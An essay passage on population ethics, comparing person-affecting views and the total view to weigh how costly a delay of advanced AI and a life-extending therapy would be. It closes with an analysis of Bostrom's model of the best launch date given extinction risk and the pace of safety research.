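For people who hold the total view, it doesn't matter who would have existed anyway. They treat each year of Ida's life as fully replacing a year of Ruth's, although the two are strangers. They can also compare Nina with Tom, who would have been born in her place. If Tom would have had 1,000 good years, the pause loses about 915 years of welfare, even though neither is worse off. But if the world has a fixed number of places, somebody else takes Nina's place in 2130 and gets the therapy five years later. That person's centuries count as much as Tom's would have, so the loss on the total view is only small.

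### Accepting that nobody is harmed

Some philosophers respond to the non-identity problem by accepting its conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Heyd thinks it makes no sense to compare a person's life with her never existing, so creating someone can't harm her, however bad her life is. David Boonin accepts the conclusion only for lives that are worth living. He admits that his view has implausible consequences. For example, it permits a risky energy policy that makes us slightly richer but releases toxic waste 500 years later, killing tens of thousands of people who would not otherwise have existed.

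Boonin's position does less to excuse delay than it might seem. Parfit (2017) explains in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* that Boonin accepts that such policies can make things go much worse, and denies only that they are wrong. In one comparison, Boonin likens them to keeping a fairly small sum that could save a distant child's life. Giving the money would be better, but most people think we may keep it. Our question is how good outcomes are, not what anyone must do, so Boonin can agree with Parfit that a future of 85-year lives is worse than one of 1,000-year lives, while insisting that nobody has wronged Nina.

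Someone could go further and deny that the outcome is any worse. Nina's short life would then be no argument against a pause, because she would not otherwise have existed. But the same reasoning weakens the case for a pause, because it rules out appeals to the interests of our distant descendants. If companies rushed ahead and left the world poor and badly governed for centuries, the people living in it would owe their existence to the rush. As long as their lives were worth living, they would have no more complaint than Nina has.

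### The No-Difference View

Parfit took the opposite approach. He imagined two medical programmes, with enough money for only one. In the first, doctors test pregnant women for a condition that would disable the child and treat those who have it. In the second, doctors test women planning a pregnancy for a different condition that would cause the same disability. This condition can't be treated but always disappears within two months, so doctors advise women who have it to wait before conceiving. With either programme, 1,000 more children a year would be born without the disability.

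Cancelling the pregnancy tests is worse for the children doctors would have cured, but cancelling the tests before conception is worse for nobody, because parents who waited would have had different children. Parfit nevertheless judged the programmes equally worthwhile, because the same number of people would have the disability whichever programme was cancelled, and those in one group would be no worse off than those in the other. On this view, which he called the *No-Difference View*, a bad effect is just as bad when it is worse for nobody.

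He also proposed a principle to explain such judgements. If the same number of people would ever live in either of two outcomes, the worse outcome is the one whose people are worse off than those who would have lived in the other. By this same-number principle, it is worse for Nina to live than for Tom to live instead. The principle does not imply that Nina's life is bad, or that she or her parents should regret it. Parfit says he could accept the same verdict about himself if he had been born when his mother was 14 and she could have given a later child a better start.

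In a later example, Parfit imagines a woman called Clare who can conceive now and have a child who will live to 40, or wait two months and have a different child who will live to 80. Most people think it would be worse if she did not wait. The gap between Nina's and Tom's lifespans is far larger. If the number of years matters in Clare's case, it is hard to see why it should stop mattering after 85, unless, as on the full-cup view, years beyond a normal lifespan are worth very little.

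By 2017 Parfit had found that fewer people accepted the No-Difference View than he had expected. Many hold what he calls a two-tier view, on which an effect that is worse for no one still matters, but less than if it were worse for someone. This would reduce the loss from a long pause without removing it. Even at a tenth of their full weight, the 915 years count for more than 90, which is longer than Nina's whole life.

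The same-number principle applies only when the same number of people live in both outcomes, and a long pause would almost certainly change how many people ever live. The principle doesn't apply to the world with a fixed number of places, where Nina and her successor live one after the other with the pause and Tom lives alone without it. It also doesn't apply to the original example, where three people live if there is a pause and two if there isn't. Someone can therefore agree with Parfit about Clare and still deny that Ida's long life makes up for Ruth's death.

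The number of people who live matters particularly when the benefit is a longer life. Parfit imagined that we discover how to live for a thousand years, but only by becoming unable to have children. If everyone chose this, human history would end with them, and he thought this would probably be very much worse than if humanity continued. The therapy in our example doesn't make anyone infertile. But if people who expected to live for centuries had few children, a pause would lead to more lives but shorter ones, and we would need a way to weigh the number of lives against their length. Parfit called the complete principle that would do this "Theory X". He never found it, although he later favoured a person-affecting principle on which being brought into existence counts as a benefit.

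### Could an 85-year life be a harm?

Many people feel that Depletion is bad because of what happens to its victims, rather than because other people could have lived better. Some philosophers try to defend this feeling by arguing that we can harm people without making them worse off. In Seana Shiffrin's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift, and it hits you on the head. You may be better off overall, but the blow still harmed you.

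Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, argues that an action harms people if it causes them pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity, even if they would not otherwise have existed. She applies this to a lax policy on radioactive waste that will give future people cancer, though they would not have existed without the policy. On her account, the good things in their lives don't justify the harm, because a safer policy would have given similar good things to other people without the cancer.

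The argument works well for Clare's child, who dies at 40, but much less well for Nina, who lives to 85. Harman measures harm against a healthy state that includes "a normal human lifespan", and 85 years is normal or somewhat longer.

Five years later, Harman (2009), in *Harming as Causing Harm*, counted disease, disability and death among harms, without requiring the death to be early. This makes it easier to object to the pause. Nina will probably have a weak heart or failing sight by the end of her life. Harman assumes that an action causes whatever would not have happened without it, so the pause causes Nina's illnesses and her death. But Tom will die too, in an accident or an epidemic if not of old age, so the only harms Nina suffers and Tom escapes are the illness and frailty of her last years.

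That is a real objection to a long pause, but it concerns perhaps ten bad years rather than 915 missing good ones. On these accounts, a harm is a bad state that someone is in, and lacking a third century of life is not a state Nina is ever in. Likewise, people who never receive a gold bar are not injured, although the person hit by one is.

Harman's standard is the normal healthy state for a member of the species, and Nina meets it because nobody in her world has lived past about 120. Other standards are easier still for her to meet. Bonnie Steinbock, for example, asks whether a life offers a reasonable promise of the things that make human lives good, such as pleasure, learning and relationships, all of which Nina's life offers. A more demanding standard would count any death from old age as early once a therapy is within reach. By that standard, everybody who has ever died of old age would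 also have died early, which some supporters of life extension would accept. Harman's account could still distinguish Nina from people born in 1600, whose parents had no way to have longer-lived children instead.

### Could it violate her rights?

An appeal to rights seems more promising, because we can violate a person's rights while benefiting her. In an example from James Woodward, an airline agent refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes, killing everyone aboard. The agent saved Smith's life but still wronged him. David Velleman argues similarly that children have a right to be born into good enough circumstances, and that they do not waive it by being glad to be alive.

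Parfit doubted that being glad to be alive counts for so little. He describes a man who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother had him at 14, and their early years were hard, but he was glad to be alive and denied that she had wronged him. Parfit thought that if the man had a right to a better start, he had waived it.

Even if Velleman is right about waivers, Nina would need a right to something that nobody before her has had. Parfit considered a milder version of Depletion in which later people live much better than we do, but less well than others would have lived under conservation. He thought no plausible theory of rights would entitle them to an even higher quality of life. Nina is in much the same position, since she lives longer than most people do today.

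In his 2017 paper, Parfit gives a more general argument against explaining these cases by what happens to the person created. Besides Clare, he imagines Sarah, who can only have children who will live to 40. Most people think it is permissible for Sarah to have a child, since its life will probably be well worth living. Clare's child has exactly the same prospects, so Parfit argues that if Clare acts wrongly, the reason must be the other child she could have had. Harman would answer that both women harm their children but only Sarah may be able to justify it, because nobody would get a similar benefit if she had no child. But this answer also depends on Clare's other possible child, and it requires the short life to be a harm.

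Parents in 1945 were in Sarah's position because they could not have given their children centuries of life, whereas the governments of 2030 in our example are in Clare's. A woman born in 1945 who lived to 85 had a life much like Nina's, and few people would say that anyone harmed her by bringing her into the world. Apart from the illnesses that the therapy would have prevented, if Nina's death in 2130 is more regrettable than hers, it is because Tom could have lived instead, for a thousand years. The narrow person-affecting view does not count this as a loss, because Tom never exists.

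## Whose losses count on the different person-affecting views?

The narrow view excludes Tom, but philosophers disagree about who counts. Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* lists more than twenty versions of the person-affecting view, many of which are hard to classify neatly. Some are stricter than others about future people, and a few include Tom.

To compare the views, suppose the therapy is ready today and governments delay it by either 10 or 150 years. Suppose also that 130 million people are born every year with or without the delay, that people live to about 75 without the therapy, and that anyone who gets it has another 1,000 good years. On the earlier estimates, about 640 million of the people now alive would die during the 10-year delay, along with about 45 million children born after it began. All 8.3 billion people now alive would die during the 150-year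 delay. Another 19.5 billion would be born during it, and nearly 10 billion of them would die before it ended, so about 18 billion people would miss the therapy. The views differ on how many of these losses count.

### Only people alive now

*Presentists* count only the people alive when the choice is made. A presentist deciding today would object to the ten-year delay on behalf of 640 million people and to the 150-year delay on behalf of 8.3 billion. If those 8.3 billion have 40 years left on average without the therapy, the longer delay would deprive them of about eight trillion years of life.

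Many people share the thought behind presentism, that we should help someone who already exists rather than create a new person who would enjoy the same amount of welfare. *Repugnance and replacement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that presentism also avoids a problem with many other theories, including many person-affecting ones. Those theories imply that it would in principle be right to kill people against their will and replace them with much better-off beings.

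The usual objection to presentism is that a person's date of birth seems a poor reason to ignore their losses. A child born next month will be as real as Ruth, and will lose as much by dying before the therapy arrives. Presentists can reply that we have ties to living people that we can't have to people who don't exist yet. That may explain why we care more about the living, but it doesn't explain why the child's early death would make the outcome no worse.

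Presentism's recommendations are also unstable, because the set of people alive keeps changing. Suppose presentists decide today to launch advanced AI in 30 years, which they think is the longest acceptable wait for people now alive. By then about 5.8 billion of today's people will still be alive, along with some 3.7 billion people under 30. The younger group didn't count when the presentists made the plan but will count fully by then, and most of its members could comfortably wait another 20 years for a safer system. The presentists of 2056 might therefore postpone the launch again.

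In a footnote to his 2026 paper, Bostrom raises the possibility that AI's launch could be postponed endlessly. If the people who control the launch are always neither very old nor very ill, they may always prefer to wait a few decades, and when the date comes a new cohort will have its own reasons for delay. He compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water, except that the launch can keep being delayed without anyone changing their mind. He expects competition between developers to prevent endless postponement in most cases, and worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

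New cohorts can also cut a delay short. Presentists in 2100 would want to cancel the rest of a 150-year delay, because everyone alive then would stand to gain. Today's presentists could try to bind their successors with a treaty, but the successors would have good presentist reasons to break it. Governments often revise old plans, so the reversal alone is no objection to presentism. The problem for presentism as an axiology is that how bad an outcome is depends on when we judge it. Nina's death in 2130 makes the outcome no worse if we judge it in 2026, but much worse if we judge it in 2070.

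### Would our ancestors have gambled everything?

Bostrom's paper counts only existing people. One critic replied online that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality. If they had, humanity would probably have died out long ago.

Whether the reasoning really recommends such gambles depends on how slim the hope is. Bostrom's simplest calculation compares about 1,400 more years of life with the 40 that people can otherwise expect. If failure kills everyone, a gamble with a chance $p$ of success increases life expectancy only when

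$$p \times 1{,}400 > 40, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > 2.9\%$$

An alchemist's elixir with a one-in-a-million chance of working would have added about half a day of life on average, so nobody should have risked 40 years for it. If later years are worth less than earlier ones, as on the health-economics curve Bostrom uses, the elixir would have needed more than about a 7% chance of working to justify that risk.

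The objection applies to anyone who thinks a life can keep gaining value without limit, because on that view even a one-in-a-million chance of a billion good years would have been worth taking.

It also applies when the chance is small but not tiny. Imagine that people in 1900 could have used a device with a 5% chance of giving everyone alive 1,400 healthy years and a 95% chance of killing them all. On average it would have given them 70 years instead of 40, so by this reasoning they should have used it, even though we would then almost certainly never have existed.

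A presentist can answer that this would have been no loss to us. That answer is consistent, but anyone who relies on presentism alone must then approve of a 95% risk of human extinction in return for 30 extra years per person. A gentler version of presentism might count what the people of 1900 wanted as well as how long they lived. Many of them hoped that their children, churches and nations would outlast them, so the device would have looked like a much worse bet to them.

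### People who exist whatever we choose

*Necessitarians* count necessary people, meaning those who will exist whether or not AI is delayed, whenever they live. This adds about 100 million children already conceived but not yet born, which barely changes the figure for the ten-year delay but raises the figure for the 150-year delay to about 8.4 billion. Hardly anyone born much later counts, because the delay changes who is born.

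This makes necessitarians reluctant to help people in the distant future even when doing so requires only a small sacrifice. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* describes a carbon policy that is slightly worse for each of the eight billion people now alive but gives much better lives to trillions of people living two centuries or more from now. Because the policy also changes who those trillions are, necessitarians must judge it worse than carrying on as usual.

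Necessitarianism also oddly implies that a more disruptive policy harms fewer people. Suppose governments introduced the 150-year delay so quietly that, for another ten years, parents conceived the same children they would have had without it. Those 1.3 billion children would be necessary people, so the delay would harm far more people than an abrupt delay would, even if people died at the same ages in both cases.

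A necessitarian can insist that the quiet delay has more victims and add a separate reason to care about how well later people live. According to Thornley, the philosophers Jacob Ross and Larry Temkin suggest that our obligations depend partly on considerations that aren't person-affecting. This is a sensible way to avoid the worst results, but in Pummer's case the conclusion then depends entirely on the separate reason.

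Thornley has some sympathy for the more basic complaint that such views make morality depend on questions of personal identity that may have no real answer. A therapy that lets people live for centuries makes this complaint harder to dismiss. If Daniel at 900 shares no memories, friends or aims with Daniel at 40, it is unclear whether they are the same person. If they are not, most of the benefit goes to people who don't exist yet, and on a narrow view a delay does much less harm than it seemed to.

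### People found in both outcomes

*Comparativists* compare two outcomes at a time and count the people who exist in both. If the only options are delay and no delay, these are the necessary people, so the figures are again 640 million and 8.4 billion.

Necessitarians and comparativists disagree once there are three options. Suppose governments can choose no delay, a ten-year delay or a 150-year delay, and that both delays go the same way for the first ten years. The 1.3 billion children born in that decade would exist under either delay, but not if there were none. Necessitarians ignore these children in every comparison. Comparativists ignore them when comparing the 150-year delay with no delay, but count them when comparing it with the ten-year delay, because the shorter delay would have given the same children the therapy. On the comparativist view, extending the delay from ten years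 to 150 therefore harms nearly nine billion people.

Comparing outcomes in pairs can lead to contradictions. Arrhenius (2003), in *The Person-Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People*, gives a case with three outcomes and three equally large groups of people, only two of which exist in each outcome. Here it is with three timetables for the therapy, and years of good life as the measure of welfare:

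| Timetable | Group X | Group Y | Group Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 85 | never exists |
| B | never exists | 1,000 | 85 |
| C | 85 | never exists | 1,000 |

Only group Y exists in both timetables A and B, and it does better in B, so B is better than A. By the same reasoning, group Z makes C better than B, and group X makes A better than C. The ranking is therefore circular, although the three timetables look equally good.

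Comparativists could say that B is better for group Y and refuse to rank the timetables overall. Arrhenius thinks this would leave far too many outcomes incomparable and give little help to someone who has to choose. Comparativists could also let the comparison between A and B depend on whether C is available. That removes the contradiction, but it requires accepting that an option nobody takes can change which of two others is better.

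Julian Savulescu suggested a softer version to Arrhenius. It counts everybody's welfare, but also treats an outcome as worse to the extent that people in it are worse off than they could have been. In the original example, the ten-year pause lowers total welfare by only 13 years, while Ruth and Daniel lose 498 between them. If their losses have the same weight as total welfare, the pause makes the outcome worse by 13 + 498, or 511 years.

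The extra weight can lead to strange rankings. Suppose there are three options: one group of people lives 1,000 years, the same group lives 300 years, or a different group lives 200 years. The 300-year outcome has a penalty of 700 years per person because those people could have had 1,000. The 200-year outcome has no penalty, so it ranks higher, even though everyone in it lives a shorter life. Savulescu's defenders could shrink the penalty, but the smaller it is, the closer their position comes to the total view.

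### People who will in fact exist

*Actualists* count everyone who has existed, exists now or will exist, and ignore people who merely could have existed. This seems less arbitrary than presentism, since Nina counts if she will be born. But whether she will be born depends on the choice we are judging.

Suppose an actualist adds up the welfare of all actual people and scores a person as zero in any outcome where that person doesn't exist. If governments impose the 150-year delay, people now alive lose about eight trillion years. But nearly ten billion people who exist only because of the delay will be alive at its end, and the therapy will give them almost ten trillion years. The ten billion who died waiting had worthwhile lives too, and many more people will follow. So the delay is better for the people who actually exist. If governments don't impose it, a different set of people is actual,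 and the delay would have prevented all of their thousand-year lives. On this view, then, whichever policy governments choose turns out to have been the right one.

The opposite happens with bad lives. If a couple has a child whose life is pure misery, the child is actual, so they should not have had it. If they don't have the child, nobody actual would have suffered, so having the child would seemingly have been fine. In *Voices from another world*, Hare (2007) rejects actualism partly because it makes an action's moral status depend on whether anyone performs it.

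An actualist can avoid this by judging each option by the people who would exist if it were chosen, a rule known as weak actualism. The couple then does wrong by having the miserable child but does nothing wrong by having no child. Under the same rule, delaying the therapy and launching it are both permissible, each for the sake of the people it would create. These verdicts are more stable, but they don't show how bad a delay would be. Alternatively, an actualist could deny that existing is better for anyone than not existing. Nina's life then no longer counts in favour of the delay, which leaves only the loss to the same 8.4 billion people as before.

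### Bad lives and good ones

Another of Arrhenius's examples shows why few philosophers are happy to ignore extra people altogether. A country adopts an energy policy that makes its present citizens slightly better off, but the waste makes future people miserable. Without the policy, those people would never have existed, and different people would have lived very good lives instead. If we compare only how the people who exist in both outcomes fare, the policy is an improvement.

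The *procreation asymmetry* is meant to prevent such verdicts. It holds that we ought to avoid creating additional bad lives but aren't required to create additional good ones (Thomas 2019, *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*). Applied to outcomes, this means that a life not worth living makes an outcome worse, while a life worth living doesn't make it better. The energy policy is then clearly bad. But if the waste left people with lives barely worth living, their hardship would again not count against the policy.

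The asymmetry barely changes how bad the delay is unless the delay causes a great deal of misery. If one in a hundred people born during the 150 years had a life as bad as an ordinary 80-year life is good, and earlier progress would have prevented all this suffering, the delay would add about 16 billion bad years, a five-hundredth of what people now alive lose. But if advanced technology were going to create enormous numbers of suffering minds, postponing it could be a large gain.

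Versions of the asymmetry differ over what good lives can justify. On the views Thornley calls very hard, good lives can never justify creating a bad life or harming someone who counts independently. On hard views, enough good lives can make it permissible to create some bad ones, but not to harm people like Ruth. On soft views, Ida's long life could make it permissible, but never obligatory, to let Ruth lose hers.

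Arrhenius doubts that the asymmetry can be defended by asking what is better or worse for the child. Broome argued that existing can't be better for a person than never existing, because if she had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom that was worse. The same argument implies that a miserable person would not have been better off never existing. A defender can reply that no comparison is needed, because creating a miserable person leaves someone with a complaint, while not creating a happy person leaves nobody with one.

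A more alarming objection is that any long future will include some miserable lives, so if the happy ones can't make up for them, it would be better for humanity to stop having children. Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, answers that our horror at this conclusion may reflect other things, such as the value we place on the survival of the species. He adds that a couple's decision not to have children also changes other people's lives, and may lead to just as much harm. This second reply is fair for one couple's choice but weak when the choice is between a populated future and none. Soft and hard views are less vulnerable to the objection because they allow enough good lives to make up for bad ones.

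### If existence can be a benefit

Parfit's *wide principle* allows that people can benefit from being created. On this principle, one outcome is worse than another if it benefits people less, and the people it benefits include those who would not otherwise exist. Ida's long life then counts alongside Ruth's loss.

Adding up benefits this way gives the same ranking as the total view. Arrhenius concludes that if existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing, then requiring a better outcome to be better for someone is compatible with total utilitarianism and rules out very little. So if the world has room for everyone, all 18 billion people who miss the therapy during the 150-year delay count.

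By 2017 Parfit preferred a two-part principle, on which an outcome is better in one way if it benefits people more in total, and in another way if it benefits each person more. In the first example, the pause does slightly worse in total (987 years against 1,000) and much worse per person (329 against 500). Parfit's revision thus gives some support to the feeling that Ida's arrival doesn't fully make up for the loss of Ruth, but that support depends on how much each person gets, not on who Ruth is.

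Broome's argument is the main obstacle to any wide principle. Arrhenius suggests getting round it by reading "better for her" as "what a benevolent observer would choose for her". Such an observer would choose a happy life over none and no life over a wretched one. This makes sense of the wide principle, but the principle still implies that a new person's gain can cancel an existing person's loss, which many people who prefer person-affecting views want to avoid.

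### The next generation, whoever they are

A head teacher might want next year's pupils to read better than this year's without knowing who they will be. If her success attracts different families to the school, she has still done what she wanted, even if no individual child reads better than they otherwise would have. Similarly, a government can care about the next generation, whoever its members turn out to be.

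Philosophers call this *de dicto* concern, or concern for whoever fits a description, and contrast it with *de re* concern for a particular individual. Hare used the distinction to explain how an outcome can be worse for "my child" or "the next generation" even when it is worse for no particular person. On this approach, the 150-year delay is bad for the people of the next century because whoever they are, they will live about 75 years, whereas without the delay the people of that century could have lived 1,000. If people now alive count too, the delay harms all 18 billion.

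Concern for the next generation gives much less reason to object to a ten-year delay than concern for people already alive does. Nearly everyone born in that decade would still be alive at its end, so the loss falls on the 45 million or so who die in childhood. Among people already alive, 640 million would die during the delay.

It is hard to choose the right description. "The people alive in 2100" would include most of us without a delay but hardly any of us with a 150-year delay, so comparing the two groups partly means comparing our own lives with our grandchildren's. If the groups also differ in size, we still have to decide whether to compare their total or average welfare. Hare's defenders can answer that our roles often determine the description. Parents are responsible for their child, and health ministers for the public, whoever they turn out to be. This answer works well for ministers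 planning a few decades ahead, but less well for a choice that alters the size and age of the whole population. Meacham also notes that a judgement about whoever fits a description is not really a person-affecting one.

### Matching strangers across outcomes

Meacham instead changes how we decide who in one outcome corresponds to whom in another. His basic rule is to choose the option that does the least harm. A person's *peak* is the highest welfare she has in any available outcome, with zero for outcomes where she doesn't exist, and the harm an option does is the total amount by which the people in it fall short of their peaks:

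$$\text{harm} = \sum_i (\text{peak}_i - w_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the welfare of person $i$ in that outcome. The sum covers only people who exist in the outcome, so nobody is harmed by not being created. But a person with a life below zero falls short of a peak of at least zero, so the rule includes the procreation asymmetry.

If Nina and Tom are simply two different people, Nina's peak is her own 85 years, and the delay does her no harm. Meacham avoids this by pairing people across outcomes as *counterparts*. Everyone who exists before the choice is their own counterpart. He then pairs as many of the remaining people as possible, even if they are strangers. If there are several ways to do this, he uses one that minimizes the harm. This pairs Nina with Tom, so her peak is 1,000 years and she falls 915 years short of it. If Daniel would live to 80 with the delay and 1,000 without it, the delay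 harms him by 920 years and Nina by 915. The total harm is 1,835 years, instead of the 920 it would be without the pairing.

This doubles the number of victims only if the delay doesn't add people. Suppose the delay also leads to the birth of Omar, who arrives later and lives for 1,000 years. Without the delay, only Tom is available to pair with Nina or Omar. Pairing him with Omar minimises the harm and leaves Nina as an extra person, who has a worthwhile life and so no complaint. The 150-year delay therefore harms 18 billion people if the same number are born either way, but only the 8.4 billion whom necessitarians count if it adds enough long-lived people. It is hard to believe that Omar's birth could make Nina's short life matter less.

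Meacham's verdicts also depend on which other outcomes are possible. Creating Nina would harm nobody if no therapy could ever exist, but the same 85 years count as a harm once a thousand-year life is possible in her place. He defends this feature of his view with Parfit's paradox about adding people and then levelling everyone's welfare. In that paradox, the intuitive verdicts on each pair of options contradict each other unless a third option can affect the comparison. He also grants that a view relying on artificial pairings might be only "person-affecting-ish", but thinks it is worth having if it solves Parfit's problems.

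In an online discussion of the paper, Meacham set out a harder case, a choice between one future with three people at welfare levels 1, 2 and 3, another with three people at level 2, and a third with nobody. In each populated future, somebody is one unit worse off than their counterpart in the other. Nobody is harmed in the empty future, so the rule requires choosing it, even though every life in the other two is worth living. This result comes from counting only shortfalls rather than from the use of counterparts, since it also follows if the same three people exist in both populated futures.

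### Before anyone knows who will be born

All these views are harder to apply when a choice's outcome is uncertain. Thomas develops general principles that reduce risky choices to choices without uncertainty, and choices affecting many people to cases involving just one. What these views imply depends heavily on whether we compare people's prospects before we know who will exist, or their lives afterwards.

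Suppose a coin toss decides whether Nina is born if governments delay AI and Tom if they don't, or the reverse. After the toss, neither exists in both outcomes, so on a narrow view the delay harms neither of them. Before the toss, each has a 50% chance of existing whether or not governments delay. Whoever is born would live 1,000 years without the delay and 85 with it, so the delay lowers each one's expected lifespan by 457.5 years, a combined loss of 915 years.

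In reality there are far more than two possible children, each with a tiny chance of existing, but the sum is the same. Someone who looks at prospects would therefore count all 18 billion people. They don't need to decide whether existence is a benefit, because each child's chance of existing is the same with or without the delay. If the delay changes how many people are born, it changes those chances too, and they would then need to decide.

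A critic can object that everyone knows in advance that the delay will leave neither child worse off than that child would otherwise have been, so it is odd to complain on their behalf just because the coin has not landed yet. The best reply is that governments have to decide without knowing how it will land, and every possible child whose interests they consider has better prospects without the delay. This reply is persuasive about what to choose under uncertainty, but less persuasive about which outcome is worse once we know who was born.

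The table shows how many people's lost centuries count against each delay. It assumes that the same number of people are born either way and that there is room for all of them.

| View | Who counts | Ten-year delay | 150-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism | People alive when the choice is made | 640 million | 8.3 billion |
| Necessitarianism | People who exist whichever option is chosen | 640 million | 8.4 billion |
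| Comparativism (delay against no delay) | People found in both outcomes | 640 million | 8.4 billion |
| Savulescu's softer version | Everyone, with extra weight for people who could have been better off | 685 million, most with extra weight | 18 billion, 8.4 billion with extra weight |
| Actualism, if existence counts as a benefit | People who will in fact exist | A gain if it happens, a loss if it doesn't | A gain if it happens, a loss if it doesn't |
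| Narrow view with the procreation asymmetry | Necessary people, and anyone whose life is not worth living | 640 million, plus any added misery | 8.4 billion, plus any added misery |
| Parfit's wide principle | Everyone who ever lives | 685 million | 18 billion |
| Hare's approach | People now alive, and later generations whoever they are | 685 million | 18 billion |
| Meacham's counterparts | People now alive, and later people paired across outcomes | 685 million | 18 billion |
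| Prospects before identities are known | Everyone who might exist | 685 million | 18 billion |

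## How long would each view wait for safer AI?

Counting the people who miss the therapy shows how much harm a delay does if it brings no benefit. If waiting also makes AI safer, the question is how long the extra safety is worth waiting for. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom answers this in detail for a view that counts only people who already exist. He estimates how many years of life they can expect and looks for the launch date that maximizes that number.

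### Launch now or never

In his simplest model, humanity either launches superintelligence today or never does. As in the earlier gamble, people can expect to live 1,400 more years if the launch succeeds and 40 if it never happens, so launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone at once is below about 97%.

The limit on acceptable risk depends heavily on how many years of life a successful launch would add. If it gave people 60 years instead of 40, they would gain on average only if the risk was below 33%.

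The 97% figure concerns averages, and few people would act on it. Bostrom himself says that hardly anyone would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. The model also leaves out the option most supporters of a pause want, which is to launch later, when the risk is lower.

### Adding the option to wait

Let $p_0$ be the probability that a launch today would kill everyone. Bostrom assumes that safety research removes the same fraction $g$ of the remaining risk every year. After $t$ years the risk is

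$$P(t) = p_0\,e^{-rt}, \qquad r = -\ln(1-g)$$

If the risk falls by 10% a year, $r$ is about 0.105, and a risk of 20% falls to 18% after one year and 16.2% after two.

Meanwhile, people go on dying. Let $m_0$ be the mortality hazard before a launch and $m_1$ the much lower hazard after a successful one. A person's expected remaining years, if the launch happens at time $t$, are

$$E(t) = \frac{1-e^{-m_0 t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0 t}\,\bigl(1-p_0e^{-rt}\bigr)\,\frac{1}{m_1}$$

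The first term is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the average length of life afterwards. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best launch date:

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\,\ln\!\left[\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right]$$

If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch at once.

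There is a best date because safety research has less and less risk left to remove. Cutting a 50% risk by a tenth saves one person in 20, but cutting a 5% risk by a tenth saves only one in 200. In this model, the share of people who die during a year of waiting stays the same, so once the risk has fallen to $(m_0-m_1)/(m_0+r)$, more people would die during another year of waiting than the research would save.

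Bostrom sets $m_0$ at 1/40 and $m_1$ at 1/1,400, to match the average lifespans in his first model. If safety improves by 10% a year, the launch should take place when the risk falls to 18.6%. That takes about eight months from a starting risk of 20%, and 9.4 years from 50%. The table shows his results for other rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk | Wait from 80% risk | Wait from 95% risk |
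|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(For a 95% risk falling by 1% a year, Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years, which appears to be a slip, since his formula gives 31.4.)

A long wait is unnecessary if AI safety improves very quickly, and often pointless if it improves very slowly. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, people facing a 50% chance of extinction would live longest on average by taking that chance immediately. Readers who find this conclusion absurd have good reason to question its assumptions, one of which is badly wrong.

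### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

Bostrom then changes the assumptions one at a time. If the initial risk is 20% and safety still improves by 10% a year, discounting future years at 3% lengthens the wait to 2.6 years. Discounting reduces the value of the expected 1,400 years to about 33 and of the ordinary 40 to about 18, so people would be risking their ordinary years for less than twice as much.

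If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait from 20% disappears again. A large enough improvement reverses the effect of discounting, because impatient people then want the better life to start soon. But even an infinitely good life after the launch would not justify launching however high the risk. Someone who dies of a heart attack the year before the launch loses the same future as someone killed by a failed launch, so making that future better raises both losses equally. With 3% discounting and 10% yearly progress, waiting is still better whenever the risk is above 34%.

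If extra years have diminishing value, as on the health-economics curve described earlier, a starting risk of 20% again justifies waiting, for 1.1 years. With a starting risk of 50%, the wait is 8.4 years.

### Pausing late

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects it to speed up once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then study that system instead of guessing what it will be like. In his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next twelve months, 5% or 10% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that.

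The best pause in these examples is often 3.6 or 16 months. The two fast periods end at those points, so the exact lengths mainly reflect his assumptions about how long researchers will keep making quick progress. The more general point is plausible. If a year of safety work achieves most when the finished system is available for study, that is the best time to pause.

Bostrom also considers developers who can reach that stage sooner. Suppose the system would normally be ten years away, launching it today would carry a 20% risk, and safety improves by only 5% a year until the system exists. The best plan in his model is to build it immediately and pause for 16 months before launching, 8.7 years ahead of schedule. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But this assumes that hurrying does no harm beyond losing years of safety work. If a rushed system were more dangerous or harder to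 study, or if competitors left no time for the pause, the same plan could be disastrous.

Testing would help to decide when the pause should end. In another of Bostrom's models, nobody knows how risky the system is, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its actual risk. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would therefore pass four out of five tests on average, so developers have to look at a series of results. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk, because developers launch sooner after good results. In both scenarios, a rule for responding to test results does better than a launch date fixed in advance.

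Improvements in ordinary medicine can also lengthen the pause. In one of the 50%-risk examples, a 16-month pause would become 6.3 years if the death rate fell to its post-launch level as soon as the system existed. With a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, it would become 14.9 years.

### Do people really die that fast?

Bostrom's $m_0$ of 1/40 gives the right average for remaining years of life but the wrong timing. A constant hazard of 1/40 means 2.5% of people die every year, starting now, and 22% die within ten years. The real figures, given earlier, are about 0.75% and 8%, because most deaths will come later, when today's young people are old. The model therefore makes the next few years of waiting look about three times as deadly as they are.

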